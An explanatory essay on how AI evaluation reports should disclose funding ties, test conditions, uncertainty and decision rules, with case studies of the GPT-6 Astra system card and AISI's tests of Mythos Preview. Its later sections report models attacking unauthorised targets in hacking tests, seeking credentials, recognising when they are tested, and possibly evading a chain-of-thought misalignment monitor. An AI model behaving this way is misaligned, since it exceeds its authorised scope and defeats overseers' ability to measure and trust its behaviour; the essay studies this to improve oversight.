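A shared fund would protect an evaluator from one angry client much better than a direct contract would. If five companies contributed equally, one that withdrew over a report would reduce the fund by 20%, while under a direct contract it could stop all payment for the work. The evaluator would still depend on the industry as a whole, and companies that belong to the Forum might prefer evaluators who don't embarrass any of them. A fund would be more convincing if people without ties to the companies chose the evaluators.

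Even a well-run fund would not change who controls access to models and publication of results. METR, for example, takes no payment from developers but still needs them for early access to models. A fund could pay for a thorough test of an unreleased model, but the developer could still refuse to provide the model or to clear the results for publication.

Developers have good reasons for some of this control. OpenAI has given assessors versions of its models without the usual safeguards, and in some cases direct access to the models' reasoning. Either might help an attacker or a competitor if it leaked. Developer review before publication can also catch factual errors. Brundage and colleagues agree that many details are legitimately confidential, and point out that companies in other industries share such information with financial auditors and product-testing laboratories under strict terms.

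The argument about expertise also has some force. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Few organisations outside the large AI companies have the equipment and skills for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods and results rather than repeat the experiment. It changed the experiment in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting others. This was useful scrutiny, but it wasn't an independent test, because OpenAI ran the experiment and produced the data.

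These arguments justify letting a developer remove a trade secret or a dangerous detail from a report, but not letting it approve the whole text. An evaluator who knows the developer has a right of approval may leave the most awkward sentence out of the first draft, so the developer never has to use that right and there is no deletion to disclose. A contract that only lets the developer correct errors and remove specified confidential facts would protect its secrets with much less risk of this self-censorship.

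Disclosure is still worthwhile without these reforms. It takes little effort, and late disclosure did damage in the FrontierMath case. But disclosing that a developer could block a report does not remove that power. Better publication terms would probably improve the reliability of reports more than only changing who pays the evaluator, and evaluators can ask for such terms in their next contract.

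### A model disclosure statement

The following statement is for an imaginary outside evaluator that tested how often a model refused harmful requests.

> The developer paid us $150,000 for this assessment, about 6% of our income this year, and gave us free use of the model. The payment did not depend on the results. We have no other contracts with the developer, but we hope to test its next model. Nobody who worked on the assessment owns shares in the developer. Two of our six testers used to work there, one of them until eight months ago. The developer approached us, and we do not know whether it approached anyone else. We chose the method and did the analysis, but the developer supplied 40 of the 240 prompts. The model refused 37 of those and 162 of our 200. We asked for 20 business days with the model and got nine, so we did not test requests in languages other than English. The developer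 had five days to read a draft. Our contract allowed it to correct errors and remove confidential information, but not to block publication or change our conclusions. We corrected one error and removed two technical details at its request. Neither removal affects our conclusions. All the tests we ran appear in this report.

The amounts help readers judge how strong a tie is. A payment of $150,000 would matter much more to an evaluator if it made up 60% of the evaluator's income. Separate results for the two sets of prompts are also more useful than a general assurance of independence. The model refused 92.5% of the developer's prompts but only 81% of the evaluator's, so reporting only an overall figure of 83% would hide a difference readers should know about.

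If a contract prevents the evaluator from disclosing something on this list, the statement can include a sentence such as "We are not free to describe the developer's review rights." If that sentence requires permission, the evaluator should ask for permission before signing the contract, while it can still refuse the work.

A developer that tests its own model can't claim independence, but it can explain how it protected the test from commercial pressure. It should name the team that ran the evaluation and the executive that team reports to, and state whether the people responsible for the release could change the method or the report's wording. It should also give the number of outside evaluations and link to every report the outside evaluators published themselves.

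## Stating what a result does and does not show

An evaluator with no ties to a developer can still claim too much, usually by describing something the test did not measure.

### From a score to a level of risk

Suppose a model correctly answers 69 of 150 questions (46%) about why virology experiments failed. An evaluator could use this result in five kinds of claim, each stronger than the last and needing more evidence.

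| Subject of the claim | Example | Evidence to add |
|---|---|---|
| Score on these items | "The model answered 69 of 150 questions correctly." | The counts, a sound answer key and accurate grading |
| Expected score on similar items | "Its expected score on such questions is 38% to 54%." | Questions that represent the larger class, and a confidence interval |
| An ability | "It can work out why a virology experiment failed." | Construct validity |
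| Behaviour in use | "It helps laboratory staff rescue failed experiments." | Tests with real users and realistic tasks |
| A level of risk | "It would not help a novice make a dangerous virus." | A threat model, tests of the safeguards, and evidence about the novice's other obstacles |

A threat model describes who might misuse the AI model, how, and which abilities they would need from it. An evaluator can use statistics to estimate the expected score on similar questions from the observed score, but a narrower interval around that estimate adds no support for the last three claims. With 15,000 questions instead of 150, the evaluator would still not know whether the model helps anyone in a laboratory.

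An easy test can rule out an ability more convincingly than it can establish one, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) asks developers to state which scores would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. It also asks whether they chose those scores before or after running the test. In its invented example, science undergraduates score 60% on a multiple-choice test on laboratory problems. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score is only minor evidence that it has that skill.

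### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which the score is evidence about that phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

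A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions covered contested ideas such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

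These percentages are approximate. One expert reviewed most of the papers alone, and when two experts reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it may miss tests that companies built for their own use, including tests of dangerous abilities.

One way to check the construct validity of a borrowed benchmark is to ask whether its questions cover the whole ability it is meant to measure. For example, AIME is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues warn that a model's AIME score would therefore not predict how the model handles larger numbers.

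Another check is whether the test also measures something irrelevant. About a fifth of the reviewed benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which some models have trouble producing. If a model solves the problem but misplaces a bracket, the evaluator records a failure of reasoning. Evaluators can detect this by testing the format separately, letting the model retry after a formatting error, or reading the wrong answers and sorting them by cause.

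An evaluator with results for many models can also compare benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two properties to look for. Convergent validity means that scores on tests of the same ability rise and fall together across models. Discriminant validity means that these scores correlate less strongly with scores on tests of other abilities. Suppose two mathematics benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 both with each other and with a history benchmark. The mathematics scores agree, but they may reflect general ability more than mathematics.

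Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics problems. Its makers also described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning", and Bean and colleagues wanted more clarity about how far success on word problems supports claims about logical reasoning. A developer whose model scores 95% on GSM8K can claim that it solves such problems well, but would need results from other kinds of reasoning task to claim that it reasons well in general.

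### Guidance on interpretation

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) excludes interpretation from its guide, but its advice on planning partly addresses it. The network advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, because the definition limits what they can later claim. It also advises them to document whether a benchmark measures the ability directly, is only related to it, or predicts some real-world outcome. An evaluator who recorded before the test that a benchmark was only related to laboratory skill would find it harder to claim afterwards that it measured that skill.

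Practice 3.3 of NIST's AI 800-2 draft covers how to report qualified claims. Researchers at Princeton University support the practice and want NIST to add more qualifications. Evaluators should not present a single run as proof that a model can do something reliably, or assume that a more accurate model is a more reliable one. The claim should also depend on how people will use the system. An agent that completes 90% of its tasks may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work, but not to work alone.

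ISED asks evaluators to explain where their results may not generalise and to state whether a test represents a typical user, a specialist or someone with malicious intent. The type of user represented limits which users a claim can cover.

STREAM is the only one of these documents that follows a result through to the developer's decision. To meet the criteria of McCaslin and colleagues in full, a developer has to publish:

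- its conclusion about the model's abilities and risk, how much each test contributed to it, and what the developer did as a result
- what evidence would have changed the conclusion, and whether it registered this in advance with a credible outsider or in public
- how much it expects performance to improve in the next few months
- how long its staff had to consider the results before release
- any notable disagreements about what the results meant.

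### Test conditions

On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the benchmark organisation ARC Prize published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, 62.7% and 99.9%. In this benchmark, models play unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions they need compared with human players. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that both scores are correct and come from different harnesses.

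The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's context window.

The two headline scores also come from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap. At the "high" setting, Astra scored 54.8% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. The effort setting mattered far more with the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% at "low" to 62.7% at "max", than with the Provider Adapter, where they never fell below 96.7%.

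Many people then compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and corrected it in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over 7.8%.

The right harness depends on the claim. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with its developer's own features. OpenAI had argued for the second approach before Astra's launch. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% after the company switched on two settings it uses in its own products.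 The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action.

OpenAI recommends comparing models on tests that use its settings. This is sensible for customers who will use the model that way, but it favours OpenAI if competitors' models run without equivalent help. TNW reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed every level with a harness built by Nvidia. The gap between Astra's 99.9% and Opus 5's 30.2% therefore mostly reflects the difference in harnesses.

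Even a score of 99.9% measures performance on only one kind of game. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much of people's work has neither. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI (artificial general intelligence), which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human.

A report should therefore print the following conditions next to each main result:

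- the exact model version and the company that served it, since companies can run the same model with different limits
- the harness, including the tools, the prompts and what the model could remember between steps
- the effort setting and any cap on time, text or number of attempts
- which safeguards were on, and how many items the model refused
- the elicitation methods and the time spent on them
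- any signs that the model recognised the test as a test
- any changes to the benchmark.

Changes to a benchmark are easy to overlook because its name stays the same. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of ProtocolQA, a multiple-choice biology benchmark. For its report on the model o3, OpenAI made the questions open-ended so that the test would be harder and more realistic. The new scores were therefore not comparable with scores on the original.

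The entry on safeguards would clear up an ambiguity in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a new test, and that Astra did so 0% of the time. The sentence doesn't specify whether Astra also ran without those safeguards. If Astra had them, part of the improvement might come from the safeguards rather than the model. The sentence also omits the number of attempts, which readers need to judge a rate of 0%.

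Models sometimes write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested, which matters most when the test measures behaviour. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report these remarks and discuss how they affect validity. Suppose a model behaves well in all 200 runs of a test but mentions a possible test in 60 of them. Those 60 runs are weak evidence of how it behaves with real users. If the evaluator counts only the other 140, the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour rises from 1.5% to 2.1%. That figure may still be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

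Reports also need a date and a list of corrections. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found changes to five published figures. Astra's published hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a hacking benchmark rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflected an effort setting that customers cannot buy. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies should have to explain what changed when they revise a published figure.

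### A score near a threshold

Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can answer at least 50% of questions like those in the virology test. The model answered 69 of 150 correctly, or 46%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 38% to 54%.

One possible decision rule compares the score with the threshold. The score of 46% is less than 50%, so the verdict is "below the threshold". A stricter rule gives that verdict only if the whole interval is under 50%. The interval extends to 54%, so the verdict under this rule is "not ruled out". Two honest evaluators could publish these opposite-sounding verdicts from the same 150 answers.

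Testing laboratories call the lenient rule simple acceptance. The strict rule adds a guard band, a safety margin between the threshold and the highest result that passes. In this test the guard band is about eight points wide, so a model would pass only if it got 62 or fewer answers right (41%).

The two rules lead to different errors. If the model's true rate is exactly 50%, simple acceptance wrongly clears it about 47% of the time. This fits the warning in TÜV Rheinland's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2022) that the chance of a wrong verdict can reach 50% for results close to the limit. The strict rule clears the same model only about 2% of the time, but it also fails to clear a model with a true rate of 40% about a third of the time. The developer of that model might then pay for unnecessary safeguards.

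A larger test reduces this conflict. With 600 questions, the strict rule would almost always clear the model with a true rate of 40%. A score of 46% would pass only on a test with more than 600 questions. When a wrong clearance could contribute to a serious accident or attack, the strict rule is the better choice, and a result of "not ruled out" should lead to more testing or precautions.

The evaluator has to choose both the rule and the confidence level in advance. Someone who saw the 46% and then switched to a one-sided 80% upper limit would get about 49%, and the verdict would change to "below".

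A guard band of this kind covers only chance error. Suppose the model refused to answer 30 of the 150 questions, and its score of 46% counts those refusals as wrong answers. It answered 69 of the other 120 correctly, or 57.5%, which is above the threshold. That figure could be too high, because the refused questions may have been harder than average. But an attacker who got around the refusals might find the model more capable than 46% suggests. An evaluator can repeat the test on a version of the model that doesn't refuse, or widen the guard band.

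The threshold can be uncertain too. In another invented example, McCaslin and colleagues give the average score of 15 experts as 62%, with an interval of about 52% to 72%. A developer that sets its threshold at "the expert average" needs a rule that allows for the uncertainty in this average as well as in the model's score.

### Decision rules in testing laboratories

Laboratories that test products or calibrate instruments face the same problem. The 2017 edition of ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for their competence, introduced the term "decision rule" for how a laboratory accounts for measurement uncertainty when it declares that something meets a specification. Under clause 7.8.6, the laboratory must document its rule, taking into account the risk of a wrong verdict. It must identify the rule in its report unless the specification already contains it. The laboratory must also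 agree on the rule with its customer beforehand.

The standard does not prescribe a decision rule. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international laboratory accreditation body ILAC, notes that no single rule suits every case.

Ireland's national metrology laboratory, part of the standards body NSAI, has a published policy on verdicts that is only a few sentences long. When a customer asks for a verdict, the laboratory includes measurement uncertainty but does not use guard bands. If an instrument has no specification, the laboratory provides only the results and their uncertainties. AI evaluators could likewise report only the score and interval when nobody set a threshold before the test, without calling the result "safe" or "low".

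It is unclear whether any frontier developer publishes a complete rule of this kind. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, but a developer could comply without explaining what happens when an interval crosses the threshold. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, has the same gap. It accepts a clearly stated rule such as "if the model reaches the threshold in three of five evaluations, it has the capability", but that rule does not settle whether a score of 46%, with an interval reaching 54%, reaches a threshold of 50%.

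AI developers arguably need to publish their rules more than laboratories do. A frontier developer often chooses the test, the threshold and the rule for its own model and profits if the model passes, whereas a laboratory usually tests someone else's product against someone else's specification. If the developer sent its rule to an outside body before testing, it would be much harder to adjust the test, the threshold or the rule after an unfavorable result.

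### Fixed rules and expert judgement

Fixed rules could displace the judgement of subject experts. A virologist who reads the answers might notice that the model failed only on questions about rare equipment, which could matter more than whether it scored 46% or 52%. McCaslin and colleagues also acknowledge that there is little consensus on how to interpret evaluation results, so experts may discover next year that a rule written today contains a mistake.

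But a decision rule fixes only the conclusion that follows from a result. Experts still choose the test, the threshold and the size of the guard band, and their opinion can be part of the rule. In an example rule by McCaslin and colleagues, a model moves to a higher risk level if it meets at least three of five conditions, one of which is that more than half of an expert panel considers stronger safeguards necessary. McCaslin and colleagues also allow developers to change a preregistered interpretation, as long as they openly acknowledge the change.

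The virologist can therefore overrule the verdict, and the report would record both the verdict and the reasons for overruling it. Without a fixed rule, readers could not tell whether the experts had applied a consistent standard or lowered it under pressure to release the model. Developers could reasonably let experts add precautions freely, but require written reasons and an outside review before experts declare a model safer than the rule indicates.

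### Three overstated sentences

The first sentence in the table is the comparison that spread after Astra's launch. The second is modelled on OpenAI's claim about authorised targets, and the numbers in its correction are invented. The third uses the imaginary virology test.

| Overstated | Corrected |
|---|---|
| "GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol." | "With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features, which is not comparable with Sol's 7.8%." |
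| "The model goes beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases." | "Without production safeguards, the model stayed within its authorised target in all 200 runs of one test. The true rate of violations on similar tasks could be as high as 1.5% (one-sided 95% limit). In 60 runs, the model mentioned that it might be in a test." |
| "The model does not have dangerous virology skills." | "The model answered 69 of 150 written questions correctly (46%, 95% interval: 38% to 54%). Under the rule we set before testing, the whole interval must be below 50% to rule out the skill. This result does not rule it out." |

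The corrected versions are too long for a headline or a chart label. A short version can leave out the details as long as it doesn't make a stronger claim, so the virology result could appear as "Virology skills: not ruled out", with the full sentence directly below.

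## Checking published reports against the standards

Several research groups have compared published evaluation reports with checklists of what such reports should disclose. They recorded whether the reports included this information but did not judge the tests themselves. Their surveys are most useful for showing what evaluators regularly leave out.

### Who evaluated, and on what terms

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between October 2023 and February 2025, against their Audit Cards template. They gave each report 0 (no information), 1 (minimal) or 2 (comprehensive) on each of nine components, and the overall average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and scope (1.25), and lowest for the evaluators' access and resources (0.35) and for integrity (0.15), which covers the choice of evaluators, their pay and their conflicts of interest.

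The integrity average comes from three reports that gave minimal information and 17 that gave none. All three were developers' own papers, one on Cohere's Aya and two on Google's Gemini models. Even these papers mostly described the people who supplied human scores for comparison rather than the evaluation team.

Outside evaluators wrote seven of the 20 reports. Their reports averaged about 0.98, against 0.80 for the developers' reports, but none of the seven scored above zero on integrity. This gap matters because readers can't guess who paid an outside evaluator, whereas a developer's stake in its own model is obvious. At least one of these evaluators, METR, has since become more open, as its report on GPT-5 showed.

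The scale is coarse, so a single sentence about access and half a page about it could both earn one point. The four Google documents in the sample had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so a company's past score is a poor predictor of its next one.

A later survey, *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside organisations appear across developers' evaluations, and some developers fund the evaluators that test their models. The survey could count only disclosed ties, and disclosure is so rare that the real number is probably higher.

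Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 governance frameworks, including laws, international declarations, government guidance and company policies. Eight required or recommended that reports disclose matters of integrity, and only two did so for the evaluators' access and resources. One of the two was the EU's, but the researchers scored the AI Act together with the third draft of its Code of Practice, which the Commission later replaced with the final text. They also gave recommendations the same score as legal duties.

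The final Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They write that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

### Settings, baselines and intervals

The technical details are often missing too. Reuel and colleagues checked 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric in their database of published results. At least one of the few settings needed to repeat the test was missing from 96.5% of them. The maximum length of the model's output was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. For tests of agents, no entry recorded the test plan or the limits on the run.

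They found 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported a score. On average, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers' contained none.

These figures partly reflect how the database was compiled. It draws on leaderboards, evaluation software and volunteers' contributions, so it may lack settings that developers printed in an appendix. The same caution applies to the documentation figure for the median benchmark, which had only 10.7% of what was expected, or about three fields out of 28. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card with descriptive information, so the median benchmark probably had no card, although its makers may have described it well in a paper.

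When more than one organisation had reported the same metric for a model, the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 groups. The 5% threshold does not allow for chance, which could explain some of these differences. Suppose two evaluators each run a 100-item benchmark once, with identical settings, on a model with a true score of 80%. If half the variance comes from differences between runs, their scores will differ by more than five points about one time in six. The rest of the disagreement is hard to explain if the evaluators did not record their settings.

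People who read the documents themselves find more. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most benchmarks, two of the researchers scored the report separately. All three then settled the disagreements and sent the result to the company for comment.

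Of the 23 criteria in the researchers' summary, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, but no single report came close to meeting that many on any one benchmark. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of o3 and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19. The researchers concluded that companies could improve considerably by copying each other. For a virology test, for instance, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no intervals.

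Two of their examples show how an omission can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not how good the model was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other papers, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. (For one test, the experts had taken a harder version.)

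The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, so o3 seemed to be no better at virology. OpenAI had used a version with one right answer per question. The test's makers later recommended a harder version that requires every correct answer. On that version o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier version may have been saturated.

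No report met the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question from a benchmark, a full account of elicitation, or the specific results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Anthropic, for example, used a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested recall of facts or the ability to plan, and one redacted question would have helped them judge.

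All three companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so the comparison is a baseline rather than a test of compliance. They were also among the most open companies at the time. The researchers excluded some other companies because their reports contained too little to compare.

The surveys also have a conflict of interest. McCaslin led the work on STREAM, and "Audit Cards" and "Evaluation Cards" likewise scored other people's documents against their own templates. A group that proposes a reporting field has some interest in finding that others leave it out. Still, the three groups used different templates and samples, and all found large gaps.

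### Ten questions for two recent reports

A reader can check a report with a short list of questions. The table applies ten such questions to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

The check of the OpenAI card covers the running text of sections 1 to 8 (safety, robustness, health, factual errors and alignment) and the start of section 9 (monitoring). It excludes the later section on the company's Preparedness Framework and the appendices. The check of the AISI post covers its text and captions, but not the longer papers it refers to. "Not found" means only that the item was not in the parts checked. It may be in a chart, an appendix or another document.

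| Question | GPT-6 Astra card | AISI on Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| How many items and runs? | Found for some tests, such as 54,218 coding tasks. Not found for several others | Runs found: "3 out of its 10 attempts". Number of shorter hacking tasks not found |
| What interval, at what level? | Found for one set of tests: "Brackets show 95% confidence intervals". Method not found | Not found. A chart shades the "min–max range across all runs" |
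| Is the test saturated? | Found: HealthBench is "approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models" | Found: undefended test networks "will no longer be challenging enough" to separate the best models |
| Were items leaked or faulty? | Partly found: OpenAI built some tests after training. Share of faulty items not found | Not found |
| Who or what graded the answers? | Partly found: GPT-5.4 Thinking for one measure. Model behind the main misalignment monitor not found | Method of counting completed steps not found |
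| How often was the grader wrong? | Not found | Not found |
| Which version, safeguards and budget? | Mostly found: many tests ran "without system-level safeguards" | Budget found: 100 million tokens. Exact version and safeguards not found |
| Who paid, and what ties exist? | Not found | Not found |
| How long did outsiders have, and who could change their text? | Time found for Apollo Research: "three days overall". Rights over the text not found | Not found |
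| What are the limits, and what was the decision rule? | Limits found. Rule for calling Astra "better aligned" not found | Limits found: "we cannot say for sure". Decision rule not found |

The table is not a fair ranking of the two documents, because the OpenAI document is a long system card and the AISI document is a blog post about one kind of test. Even so, both omit the same information as the reports in the older surveys. Neither had an entry for payment or for the grader's error rate.

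### The Astra card

OpenAI was most thorough on saturation. It dropped two tests of prompt injection (malicious instructions hidden in material the model reads) because recent models had saturated them. It also recommended a newer health benchmark over HealthBench, on which its models now score so similarly that the differences may be noise. It still published HealthBench scores, so readers can compare Astra with earlier models.

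Missing counts are a more serious problem, particularly when a result is zero. In one test, OpenAI gave the models extremely hard hacking tasks and planted an easier, unauthorised target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked that target in 55.4% of runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. The text does not give the number of runs, but Astra solved the assigned task honestly 1.3% of the time, and a share that rounds to 1.3% requires at least 75 runs. With 75 independent runs, Astra's true attack rate could be as high as 3.9% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval). With 3,000 runs, the limit would be 0.1%. Readers need the number of runs to tell how low the rate is, and OpenAI could have reported it.

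OpenAI says more clearly in the card than in its launch post that the tests of whether models obey restrictions ran without safeguards. It also warns in the card that a rate of zero in this test does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

OpenAI published enough data to check its claim that Astra received "roughly half as many flags" as Sol for serious misaligned behaviour. It replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with each model. An automated monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's at severity 3 or higher, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance.

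It is harder to judge whether Astra misbehaves less, because flags could also fall if the monitor missed more. OpenAI identified misalignment from the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before they answer. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Suppose the monitor catches 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60% of Astra's, and never raises a false alarm. The true numbers would then be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a reduction of 38% instead of 53%. Separate error rates for the two models would settle this, but none were found. People could also have read all 107 flagged responses, but no count of the ones they confirmed was found either.

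OpenAI did publish several findings that weaken its headline result. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. In the replayed tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

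Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found test awareness even more often in its own scenarios, in 41.1% of samples at one effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. It had three days for the assessment and could see the model's chain of thought for two of them. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. In the card's summary, OpenAI calls Astra "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol" and mentions that test awareness limits the evidence, but leaves out Apollo's conclusion.

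The card also has a dated change log. Six days after release, OpenAI expanded the limitations in the alignment section. On 22 September it corrected Astra's health scores because it had run the tests with the wrong setting. These changes are documented, unlike the unexplained edits that *Fortune* found in the launch post. The log would be more useful if it showed the old values next to the new ones, so that anyone who quoted the first version could see the size of the error.

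### Three successes in ten

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI's main claim is that the model can carry out such an attack on a small, weakly defended network. One success would have been enough to show this, and the model succeeded in three out of ten attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often it succeeds, with a 95% Wilson interval of 11% to 60%.

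A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the model. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's finding that this version succeeded in six of ten attempts and reports that it outperformed earlier versions. The interval for six out of ten is 31% to 83%. If both versions had the same true success rate of 45%, chance would still produce a gap of three or more successes about 26% of the time. The results on this simulation are therefore compatible with either a large improvement or no improvement.

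The newer version also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, after the first version had failed to complete it. This is further evidence of improvement, but again weak. If AISI had also made ten attempts in April, and both versions had a true success rate of 15%, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time. There is stronger support for the simpler claim that a model had now completed both simulations.

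AISI would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), so testing each version could take up to about four billion tokens, which few evaluators could afford. AISI could have reported the interval without running any more attempts, and this would have shown journalists that the doubling was not established.

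AISI shows variation in its chart of completed steps by shading the range from the worst run to the best. This range is easy to mistake for a confidence interval, but more runs narrow a confidence interval and can only widen the range. For three of the models, the number of runs falls from 15 to 5 once the budget passes 10 million tokens, so the shaded band will tend to narrow at that point even if the models are just as variable as before. AISI marks the drop with a dashed line and gives the numbers of runs in the caption, so a careful reader can allow for it.

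The model's missing version details matter more than they seemed to in April. Once AISI had tested two versions under the name "Mythos Preview", a reader who saw only that name could not tell which result applied. A date or version number would have prevented the confusion.

AISI interprets its results carefully. Its simulated networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI does not claim that Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that comes first, so AISI does not conclude that it is bad at such attacks.

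### Whether companies act on reports

Fuller reports would matter less if nobody acted on them. The best evidence so far on whether companies act is a Belfer Center study by Casper and co-authors, who found no specific and proportionate public response to 86% of outside evaluators' significant findings. They started with 1,120 findings about frontier models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. They classed 211 as adverse findings that might pose a credible hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk. Companies had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response to 25 of the 179.

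A response counted only if it was a concrete measure, such as a new safeguard, a change to the model or a restriction on access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. This test is demanding, as the Astra card shows. In simulated hacking tasks, AISI found that Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they restricted access more explicitly. OpenAI published the finding in the card and released Astra with a new system that monitors its use of tools. In sections 1 to 8 of the card, OpenAI does not present the monitor as a response to AISI's finding, so based on those sections it would not count, even if the finding influenced it.

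The study therefore shows only how often the public can see a company's response to an evaluation, and can't show how often evaluations change the company's decisions. But an undocumented fix is of little use to customers or regulators, because they can't check whether it worked. A developer could make its response clear by stating under each outside finding in its system card what it changed, or why it changed nothing.

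Better reports may do even less to change public policy. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten experts and heard that other evaluators use evaluation reports more than policymakers do. Policymakers have little time and often read only the broad conclusions. The interviews were few, but they fit with the Belfer Center's results, which show only one case of binding action among the 211 adverse findings.

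Casper and co-authors compared AI evaluators with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up might make AI companies respond more consistently. A reporting standard provides only part of this, because it can require a company to publish a finding, but someone else has to require a response and check it.

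### The cost to small evaluators

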